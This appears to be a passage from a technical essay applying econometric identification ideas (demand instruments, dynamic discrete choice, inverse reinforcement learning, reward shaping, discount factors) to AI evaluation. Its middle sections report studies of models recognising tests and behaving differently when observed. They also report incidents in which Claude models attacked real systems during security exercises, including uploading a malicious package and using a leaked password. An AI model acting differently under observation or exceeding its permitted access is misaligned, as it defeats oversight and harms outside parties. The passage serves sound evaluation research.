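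The analyst can use these "recentred" instruments to reject wrong demand functions. Any candidate function implies how appealing each product is apart from its price. If that implied appeal is correlated with a recentred instrument, the candidate counts some of the effect of price as appeal. The remaining requirement is that the shocks and characteristics vary enough to reveal every such mistake. Borusyak and colleagues call this faithfulness, and they regard it as a requirement on the strength of the variation, not an economic assumption. If it is met, all the candidates that are not rejected agree about the effects of price changes.

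They can still disagree about changes to the characteristics themselves. Suppose a seller stocks organic coffee only in towns that would have bought plenty of coffee anyway. The analyst can learn what a price rise would do in each town, but not what switching to organic coffee would do in the other towns.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

The company with the purchasing agent could set up a test in which the cheaper cleaning fluid is harmful. But a catalogue whose cheapest item injures people looks like a test, and the agent may act differently if it believes it is being tested. Harm and the appearance of a test would then occur together, much as quality and price did in the two towns.

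Let τ be the extra weight that the agent puts on avoiding harm when it thinks it is in a test, and set σ to 1. The agent takes the cheaper of two safe items 88 per cent of the time, so its log-odds are 2. If it takes the harmful item in only 2 per cent of tests, its log-odds there are about −4, so η + τ is about 6. The test results don't determine how the 6 is divided between η and τ. If all of it is η, the agent will take the harmful item in about 2 per cent of real purchases. If η and τ are 3 each, it will do so in 27 per cent, and if all of it is τ, in 88 per cent.

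Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a general problem of identification. An evaluation regime E is a test procedure that can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. An alignment hypothesis θ describes how the system would behave in every possible history, for instance by maximising a certain reward function. The system may also receive a signal Z, such as the format of the prompt, so its policy is π(a | h, z), the probability of response a given history h and signal z. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about the test. This definition covers a system that copes badly with unfamiliar formats as well as one that behaves well only under observation, and neither needs to have thoughts about tests.

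A test can verify a hypothesis if no other hypothesis is observationally equivalent to it under that test. Santos-Grueiro's theorem states that a test cannot do this under three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of histories. Second, the possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal. Third, at least two hypotheses imply identical behaviour throughout the test, for every signal the test can produce, but different behaviour elsewhere. The proof is that the probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's inputs, the signals and the system's responses. All three have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so the records do too, and further testing within the regime cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

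The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The same conclusion would follow for a system that took no notice of tests but behaved differently on some input that the evaluator never tried. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the assumption plausible even after very broad testing. The system could respond to the same request one way with the signal and another way without it. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the result as conditional, and denies that it makes tests useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

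A simulation illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails always flanked the bridge in the tests, but only half of the time in deployment. Over 100,000 test runs, an agent that always avoided lava failed in 0.009 per cent and an agent that took a risky short cut whenever guardrails were sparse failed in 0.008 per cent. In deployment, they failed in 0.024 and 48.381 per cent of runs respectively. Santos-Grueiro also produced a small language model whose behaviour matched the announced setting, test or deployment, on every held-out prompt when the announcement used a fixed wording. When the announcement was paraphrased, the model's behaviour matched in only 15.9 per cent of cases, and two thirds of its responses did not have a valid form. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

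Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Let R be the setting, with each equally likely, and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between signal and setting, which is zero when the signal reveals nothing. If the setting affects behaviour only through the signal, then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of responses. Suppose a signal indicates the right setting 60 per cent of the time in both tests and deployment. The mutual information is then about 0.02 (in natural units), so no response can be more than about 20 percentage points likelier in one setting than in the other. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 86 points and rules out very little.

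### How well models recognise tests

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the same framing but does not claim that anyone can measure this information directly. Researchers can measure how well models recognise tests when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use and had 12 models judge which were which. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

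Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what models notice without a prompt, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the transcripts. In a separate comparison, which model had produced a transcript of ordinary use accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like.

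Some models that seem to recognize a test are only recognizing its format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a similar task on 37 models whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. To separate format from purpose, they then used prompts in which some test questions looked like casual chat and some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions. The score of one version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and that of one version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491. A tester can deal with a model of this type by changing the format, which is easy to do.

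Models' unprompted comments about being tested are harder to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. There is some evidence of unspoken awareness in other models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5 also describes that model's awareness of tests as significant and not always stated.

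Developers and testers have begun to qualify their conclusions for this reason. Ivanov notes on the forum LessWrong that Apollo said it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and asks readers to consider the lack of failures together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

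Recognising a test need not change what a model does. Comparing responses that mention a test with responses that don't can't show whether it does, because a more alarming request may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing, without either causing the other. This is the same mistake as comparing the two towns. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a version of this problem in an experiment that deleted such remarks from a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model brought up testing again in some continuations, and it refused more often in those than in the rest. Comparing only the continuations without further remarks would not help, because they come from different selections of cases. The paper concludes that a clean causal test probably has to suppress such thoughts throughout the response.

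### Four incidents at Anthropic

Most discussion of this problem concerns models that behave better in tests, but a model can also behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

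In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository of Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning described the internet as simulated throughout. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read them that way in about 1 per cent of its actions.

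Anthropic said in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note. A model's stated belief is therefore an imperfect measure of whatever governs its actions.

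To find out what did govern the models' actions, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet made the model drop its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of continuations.

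The other models responded to different changes. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, and never when the researchers made the company look fictitious. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference: the model acted against the target in 67 per cent of reruns with the record and 69 per cent without it. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero.

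These experiments continued transcripts that already contained harmful behaviour, which may have made further harmful behaviour more likely. Anthropic also built new simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, the result does not show what they would do in a real system that they recognised as real.

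### Randomised cues as instruments

Consumers rarely cause this problem for economists, because someone buying coffee does not know or care that an economist will study the receipts. The seller does respond to demand when setting prices, but economists can get around this by using price changes caused by cost shocks. A regular customer who guessed that the shop was trying out prices, however, might refuse an expensive bag in the hope of a cheaper one next week, and the shop would then overestimate how strongly price deters people. People in choice experiments who don't take implausible products seriously, a problem Carson and colleagues warned about, are more like an AI system that dismisses its surroundings as simulated.

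Testers choose scenarios as sellers choose prices, so this part of the comparison holds well. If testers put harmful options mainly in artificial-looking scenarios, the presence of a harmful option becomes correlated with how artificial the scenario looks. Randomisation can remove this correlation. Testers can give copies of the same system the same task and randomly choose which copies see a cue that suggests a test. Comparing the copies' behaviour then shows the cue's effect.

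Using the cue as an instrument for the system's belief asks for more. If the cue works only by changing the belief, and that belief has a constant effect, then

effect of belief = (change in behaviour) / (change in belief)

Just before the upload, signs of a real system changed Mythos 5's stated belief by 77 percentage points but hardly changed its behaviour, so the estimated effect of belief on behaviour is about zero. But the blunter statement did stop the original plan. This means that the effect is not constant, the model's statements did not track its belief, or the blunter statement also affected behaviour in some way other than through belief.

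It is hard to rule out that a cue changes behavior through other information it carries. A wholesale cost makes a good instrument partly because customers never see it, but a cue works only if the system sees it, and it nearly always carries other information. The notice that restrained Opus 4.7 described a production system and also forbade access, so an analyst who took it only as evidence that the situation was real would have attributed the restraint to the wrong belief.

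A second cue can expose such a failure. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, some with a note that the situation was real and others with a note that a grader would assess the response. If the notes worked only by changing the models' belief about whether they were being tested, they should have pushed behaviour in opposite directions. Instead, both lowered the average compliance rate, from 18.0 per cent to 12.2 and 13.2 per cent. The notes must have had some other effect, perhaps by suggesting that the response mattered.

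The same doubt applies to an argument in *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines whether models' values bias their answers in a betting task involving donations to charity. The researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. They reasoned that the note would make no difference if the models had already secretly recognised the test, so they treat its effect as evidence that such recognition did not cause the bias. But the note could affect answers in some other way, even if a model already knew it was being tested.

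Randomised cues are more convincing when several differently worded cues shift the system's belief that it is being tested in the same direction and change its choices in proportion to that shift, and when the researcher can measure the belief without relying on what the system reports. The cues must also make the system believe that some of the tests are real use. Suppose the purchasing agent's log-odds of taking the harmful item are 2 − 6q, where q is the probability that it assigns to being in a test. If removing an obvious cue lowers q from 0.99 to 0.95, the agent takes the item in 2.4 per cent of tests instead of 1.9 per cent, and detecting that difference would take many thousands of runs. In real purchases, with q at 0.05, it would take the item 85 per cent of the time.

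A tester who only wants to predict behaviour in deployment doesn't need to measure belief, because reproducing the conditions of deployment is enough. OpenAI researchers have proposed starting from real conversations and having a new model write the final reply. When Li and colleagues tried this, the original model's style still affected how test-like the transcripts seemed after they had replaced the last nine messages. Randomising also covers only the cues the tester has thought of. If the agent responds to some other feature that every test shares, such as a catalogue that never goes out of date, the randomised tests will give consistent results that may not match what the agent buys in deployment.

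## Separating present reward from expected future reward

The purchasing agent sometimes pays a fee to open an account with a wholesaler. It may find opening accounts rewarding in itself, or it may dislike the fee but pay it because it expects cheaper supplies later. This problem did not arise with the coffee shop's customers, because we assumed that buying a bag today did not affect their choices tomorrow. When choices have later consequences, an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in every state may still be unable to separate present reward from expected future reward.

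### The value of an action

The standard economic model of such choices comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust 1987). It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the bus's mileage since the last replacement. Keeping an old engine avoids a large bill now but leads to higher costs later, so Zurcher had to consider future costs as well as this month's.

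Let V(s) be the total reward that an agent expects from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The choice-specific value of action a is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′) | s,a]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the possible next states, using the transition probabilities T. Suppose that running an old bus for another month costs 2 and replacing its engine costs 9. From next month on, Zurcher expects a total of −30 with the old engine and −20 with a new one. If γ is 0.9, Q is −2 − 27 = −29 for running the bus and −9 − 18 = −27 for replacing the engine. Replacement is the better choice although it costs more now.

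The probability of each action follows the logit rule, with Q in place of utility:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

With σ = 1, Zurcher replaces this engine 88 per cent of the time.

We still need an equation for V. Each action has the same kind of random term as in the static model, here with mean zero and scale σ, and the agent draws new terms every period. It takes the action with the highest total of Q and the random term, so the value of a state is the highest total that the agent can expect before it sees the terms. The probability that the highest total is below some number x is the product of the probabilities that each total is below x. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through this product and finds that the highest total has the same distribution as a single random term, shifted upwards by σ log Σ exp(Q/σ). Since a single term averages zero,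 the shift is the expected highest total. Writing out Q then gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp((r(s,a) + γE[V(s′) | s,a])/σ)

The ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest Q instead. The soft version is a smooth approximation to that maximum and exceeds it by at most σ log k when there are k actions. For example, if σ is 1 and two actions are each worth zero, V is log 2, or about 0.69. The state is worth more than either action because the agent can choose whichever has the larger random term each time.

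V appears on both sides of the equation, but only one function solves it. A computer can find the solution by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, 22 rounds remove about 90 per cent of it.

### Unseen tastes or a preference for randomising

Maximum-causal-entropy IRL arrives at the same equations without any unseen tastes. In this model, the agent chooses a probability for each action and earns a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is σ times the entropy of its policy, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In state s, the agent maximises

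Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) − σ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) to be the same for every action, and only the logit probabilities meet this condition and sum to one. The common value, σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), is also the maximum, so V again satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

Kang concludes that, with the same reward function and discount factor, both models give the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of sequences of states and actions. A record of states and actions therefore cannot be evidence for one model over the other.

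The models explain the randomness differently. Shum's *Lecture notes* on Rust's article point out that without unseen terms, the economic model could not explain why Zurcher would replace the engine of only one of two buses with the same mileage. With unseen terms, it can explain this by, for example, an odd noise in one engine. An agent that values randomising would sometimes treat the two buses differently even if they were identical in every respect. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention that Matějka and McKay derive the logit rule from the cost of gathering information, but only for a choice made once. Machine-learning engineers use the bonus because it keeps an agent trying every action during training. An AI system trained with such a bonus may therefore fit the explanation that the agent values randomising better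 than Zurcher does.

More data could help show whether Zurcher responds to something the analyst hasn't recorded or chooses partly at random. If he responds to engine noise, an analyst who starts recording it will predict his engine replacements better, whereas no extra data will make random choices more predictable. The assumption that the agent draws new tastes every period is also doubtful for buses, since an engine that sounds bad in May will probably sound bad in June. Rawat and Rust say that economists make this assumption largely because it simplifies the computation.

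### One policy, many rewards

Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). We can replace Q by its definition and rearrange:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a]

A long enough record reveals π and T. Suppose the analyst also knows γ and σ. The only unknown on the right-hand side is then V, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy provides no information about it. Their Theorem 1 starts from a policy that gives every action a positive probability and from any function v, which can assign any number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that has v as its value function and leads to the observed policy:

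r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a]

The main step of the proof is short. With this reward, and v as the value of the next state, Q(s,a) is σ log π(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

σ log Σₐ π(a|s)exp(v(s)/σ) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation, and since there is only one solution, v is the value function. Putting this Q into the logit rule returns the observed policy.

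Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so there are n more unknowns than observations. For example, an agent with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 unknown rewards, but its policy provides only 4,000 independent numbers. Adding a sixth action would not help, since it would add 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 observations.

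Adding a constant c to v in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. This accounts for one of the n free numbers, and it is harmless because it changes only the level of reward. The other n − 1 change the rewards of some actions relative to others.

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Suppose γ is 0.9, σ is 1, and the agent chooses each action half of the time in both states. The logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69. Two choices of v give these rewards:

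| State and action | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| A, move | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| B, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| B, move | −0.69 | 9.31 |

Both columns fit the policy perfectly. In the second, moving from A to B gives an immediate reward of −9.69 but puts the agent in a state worth 10, or 9 after discounting. The choice-specific value of moving is −9.69 + 9 = −0.69, the same as for staying. In state B, staying is worth 0.31 + 9 and moving is worth 9.31 + 0, so the agent is again indifferent.

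The difference between the columns works like a deposit. The agent pays 9 when it enters B, earns 1 in interest each period it stays there, and gets 10 back when it leaves. To an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 10 next period is worth exactly 9 now, so the deposit gives it no reason to change its behaviour. If A means having no wholesale account and B means having one, the first column describes an agent that does not care whether it opens or closes the account, while the second describes one that strongly dislikes opening it and strongly likes closing it.

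### Reward shaping

Engineers already knew this family of rewards from a different problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward function leave an agent's best behaviour unchanged. Engineers often add rewards to speed up training, such as a point for every step towards a goal, but careless additions can backfire. For example, a robot that gains a point for stepping towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away can collect points for ever by going back and forth.

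Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this by giving each state a potential Φ and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. In the discounted sum of these bonuses along a path, the amount for arriving in each state cancels the amount for leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions cannot change. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, this is the only kind of change certain to preserve the best behaviour, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number.

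In Cao and colleagues' formula, v corresponds to −Φ. Shaping helps engineers by speeding up training without altering the goal, but it makes the goal harder to infer from behaviour. If an agent follows the logit rule in a given environment, the rewards that fit its policy differ only by shaping. Even more rewards fit an agent that always takes its best action, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set for that case.

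The economists Magnac and Thesmar had established essentially the same limit in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which worked out exactly how far choice data fall short of identifying the model. Abbring and Daljord restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, and any rewards for one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the observed choices. The unrestricted model can therefore fit any record of choices, so a good fit is no evidence that the estimated rewards are correct. Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of setting each reward equal to log π(a|s), which amounts to choosing v = 0. These rewards fit the choices perfectly but only restate the policy.

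The same restatement can still answer some questions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses log π(a|s) as a substitute reward to compare how well different policies would serve the agent in the same environment. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given starting state, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the example, an agent that starts in A gets a discounted total of about −6.9 in both columns of the table, whether it always stays or always moves. The choice of column matters for questions about what the agent finds rewarding or how it would behave if its actions had different consequences.

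### Anchor actions

The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. This anchor action supplies n assumptions, one for each free unknown. Kang sets out how an analyst can then recover everything else. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their choice-specific values. For the anchor action a₀, the reward formula becomes

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′) | s,a₀]

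These n linear equations in n unknown values have one solution. It gives every Q, and subtracting γE[V(s′) | s,a] from Q leaves the rewards.

In the two-state example, an analyst might use "stay" as the anchor and set its reward to zero in both states. The equation for A is then V(A) = 0.69 + 0.9V(A), so V(A) is about 6.9, and V(B) is the same. The reward for moving also comes out as zero in both states. These rewards match the first column apart from the level, and they fit the data as well as either column, but they are wrong if the second column is true.

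In the second column, the reward for staying in B is only 1 higher than the reward for staying in A. The anchor leaves out this difference, so the analyst misses a gap of 10 between the values of the two states. An agent that stays in B receives the extra 1 in every period, which adds up to a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 when γ = 0.9. The estimated rewards for moving are then wrong by about 9 or 10, depending on the direction. With γ = 0.99, ignoring the same difference of 1 would misstate the gap in values by 100.

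Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict the preferences that the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The model can still fit any policy with an anchor, but the anchor is not a free normalisation by Lewbel's test, because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and can lead to wrong predictions.

The analyst needs an anchor action whose reward does not depend on the state, or depends on it in a way the analyst already knows. If the anchor's true reward is the same in every state but not zero, all the estimated rewards are off by that amount, which is harmless.

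Replacing a bus engine comes close, because a new engine costs about the same whatever the mileage of the old one, and the company knows the price. Quitting can also be a good anchor. A consumer who cancels a subscription and leaves the market no longer cares about the supplier's prices, so van der Laan and colleagues consider zero a reasonable reward for an outside option. But the reward for buying nothing this week depends on the state, because a household that has run out of coffee loses more by not buying any than one with a full cupboard. The reward for quitting can also depend on the state, since a firm that closes can sell its machines and some firms have more to sell than others.

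Several of an AI system's actions could serve as anchors, but the case for each is weak. It could wait, but waiting is worse when a task is urgent. It could refuse a request, but developers generally train systems to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the reward for refusing probably varies with the request. Handing a task to a person may be more attractive when the task is hard. Ending the session is most like quitting, because no later rewards follow. But a system might value ending a session differently depending on whether it had finished its task, and whether it does is one of the things an observer would want to learn. A further problem arises if the system never takes the proposed anchor action, because the method uses the logarithm of that action's probability, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

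Developers know what reward they gave each action in training, but the system's own reward may differ. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to go right. A training reward of zero for some action would be evidence about the system's own reward for it, but an analyst who relied on it would still be assuming that the two rewards agree in every state.

One version of adversarial IRL instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, staying in A and moving from A must then have the same reward. This is possible only if v(A) = v(B), which rules out the second column and leaves only the level of reward free. Kang explains that this approach recovers rewards only if the consequences of actions are also certain, the states are sufficiently connected, and training has reached its exact optimum. The assumption also excludes agents that care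 about their actions as well as the results, such as one that avoids lying even when a lie would lead to the same state.

### The discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows γ. Suppose the agent in the example now moves from A 73 per cent of the time and still moves from B half of the time, with "stay" still an anchor with a reward of zero. If γ is 0, the agent ignores the future, and its rewards are 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for moving back. If γ is 0.9, the rewards are about 6.6 and −5.6. An observer who doesn't know γ can't tell whether the agent mildly likes moving to B or gains a lot each time it goes there and loses nearly as much each time it returns.

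Economists often just choose a plausible value for γ, such as 0.95. To estimate γ from choices, they look for something that changes an agent's future prospects without changing its present reward. Abbring and Daljord call the assumption that present reward is unaffected an exclusion restriction, and it serves a similar purpose to an instrument for price. One of their examples is a study by Rossi of petrol stations that give customers points towards a reward. A full tank is equally useful today however many points a driver has, but a driver with more points will get the reward sooner. Rossi found that drivers bought petrol more often as their points accumulated, which suggests that they were looking ahead.

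Another example comes from Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug programme. In data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their annual total was between $275 and $2,510, then all further costs until the total reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future spends less only after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead and is close to that threshold late in the year spends less before reaching it.

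To see how much such a comparison reveals, take two states, x₁ and x₂, in which action a has the same present reward. Let L be the log-odds of choosing a over an anchor action with a reward of zero, and set σ to 1. Then

L(x₁) − L(x₂) = γ[F(x₁) − F(x₂)]

where F(x) is the difference between the expected value of the next state after a and after the anchor. If F were known, we could divide one difference by the other to find γ. But F depends on V, which itself depends on γ, so more than one discount factor may solve the equation.

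Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which the agent chooses action a 50 per cent of the time in one state and 49 per cent in another. Discount factors (γ) of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the resulting difference in log-odds of 0.04. The agent gives the next period little weight if γ is 0.34 and much more if γ is 0.95, but its prospects in the two states differ by about 0.12 in the first case and only about 0.04 in the second. They prove more generally that an informative comparison narrows γ to a set of separate values, only finitely many of which lie outside the immediate neighbourhood of 1.

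Abbring and Daljord show that many applied economists had misread Magnac and Thesmar, whom they often cited for the belief that one exclusion restriction was enough to determine γ. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction does give a single value, 0.31 in the three-state example, but it concerns the difference between two sequences of choices. In one, the agent takes a now and the reference action next period. In the other, it takes the reference action both times. In both, it chooses optimally afterwards. It's hard to think of a natural event that would change the agent's prospects but leave this difference unchanged.

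In some problems, the simpler restriction gives a single discount factor. Replacing a bus engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement does not depend on the old engine's mileage, and the equation has only one solution. However, Abbring and Daljord doubt that the restriction holds here, since it would require two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run. A firm deciding whether to enter a market can also reveal its discount factor, but only if entering is costly. If it could enter and leave for free, it would maximise each period's profit, and its choices would not show how it weighs the future. The same is true of an AI system's choices in a test of separate questions with no later consequences.

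A known final period helps too. No future rewards follow the last period, so choices in it reveal present rewards relative to the anchor. If rewards stay the same over time, choices in the second-to-last period then reveal γ. A tester could use this by telling an AI agent how many steps remain in a task, provided the agent believes it and what the agent values does not change as the end approaches.

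This all assumes that the agent discounts each further step by the same factor. People often put extra weight on the present. Economists model this with a second parameter, β, which reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both parameters requires at least two exclusion restrictions. In a problem with three periods, β and the ordinary discount factor affect second-period choices only through their product, so separating them also needs choices from the first period.

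The company with the purchasing agent could try its own exclusion restriction by offering the agent some wholesale accounts that last a month and others that last a year, at the same fee. If the agent opens the longer ones more often, and the length of an account does not affect its reward for opening one, then it is looking ahead. This comparison alone would not show whether it is looking ahead to cheaper supplies or to the reward of holding an account.

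## What a change of environment breaks and what it reveals

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the forecasting models of the time could not predict the effects of a new government policy. The models consisted of people's decision rules, such as how much a household saves out of a given income. People choose these rules to suit their circumstances, so when a new policy changes the circumstances, the rules change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and their usual answer is to estimate preferences instead. If preferences stay the same when policy changes, an analyst can work out which rules people will adopt. Gillingham and colleagues did this for Danish car taxes.

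Cao and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to look for an agent's actual reward in IRL. But behavior recorded in one environment fits a family of rewards that differ by shaping. Before using one of them to make a prediction, the analyst needs to know whether the others would lead to the same prediction.

### Which predictions survive

The agent that chooses between "stay" and "move" in two states, A and B, picks each action half of the time. Its discount factor is 0.9 and σ is 1. One reward function that fits these choices gives −0.69 for every action. Another works like a deposit. Compared with the first, it gives 9 less for moving from A to B, 1 more for staying in B, and 10 more for moving back to A. The table shows the predicted frequency of "move" under each reward function after three different changes.

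| Change | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Move" earns an extra 1 | 73% in both states | 73% in both states |
| The reward for "move" is half as large | 59% in both states | 63% in A, 41% in B |
| "Move" stops working in A | 50% in both states | 0.01% in A, 16% in B |

In the last case, an agent with the second reward would pay the deposit in A and get nothing for it. It would also become reluctant to leave B, since it could never return.

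We can see why the first change is safe by writing out how the two rewards differ:

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s,a]

Here w(A) is 0 and w(B) is 10. Adding the same known amount to r₁ and r₂ leaves the difference between them as it was, so they still lead to the same behaviour. But the last term uses the old transition probabilities. If Ẽ is the average under the new ones, the two rewards would have to differ by w(s) − γẼ[w(s′) | s,a] to remain equivalent. Instead, r₂ contains an additional

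γ(Ẽ[w(s′) | s,a] − E[w(s′) | s,a])

When "move" stops working in A, this is 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9, which reduces the odds of moving by a factor of about 8,000.

Halving a reward also halves the shaping in it, so the shaping no longer cancels out. Even the level of reward matters here, although it made no difference before. If all four rewards were 0 instead of −0.69, the agent would still move half of the time after the reward for "move" was halved. Fixing the level is therefore a free normalisation, by Lewbel's test, for the first prediction in the table but not for the second.

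In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) provide a general framework for telling identified counterfactuals from unidentified ones, covering changes in the available options as well as in rewards. They give examples of both kinds in each of their two applications, which are firms entering and leaving a market and agricultural land use.

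The analyst can still predict the agent's choices after an action is removed, because the rewards in the family still differ only by shaping over the remaining actions. Adding a new action generally makes the predictions unreliable, even if the analyst knows its immediate reward. Whether the agent chooses the new action also depends on how much it values the states that the action leads to, and that value differs across the rewards in the family.

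For Harold Zurcher's buses, then, every reward that fits his record predicts the same response to a known discount on new engines, provided the analyst knows how much utility a dollar is worth to him. If new engines instead wore out half as fast, the transition probabilities would change, and the prediction would depend on the anchor the analyst had chosen. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, concludes that the data give an exact answer for only a limited set of counterfactuals in dynamic models, and examines how far the data can narrow down the answers to the others.

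### Small changes in the environment

While the environment stays the same, the ambiguity does little harm. Skalse and Abate show that if an agent follows the logit rule, any reward that fits its behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. If the agent always takes its best action, a reward that fits its choices has the same best policies but may rank the others differently.

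These guarantees disappear if the transition probabilities change in even one state. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the change, the rewards consistent with the old behaviour include some that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment.

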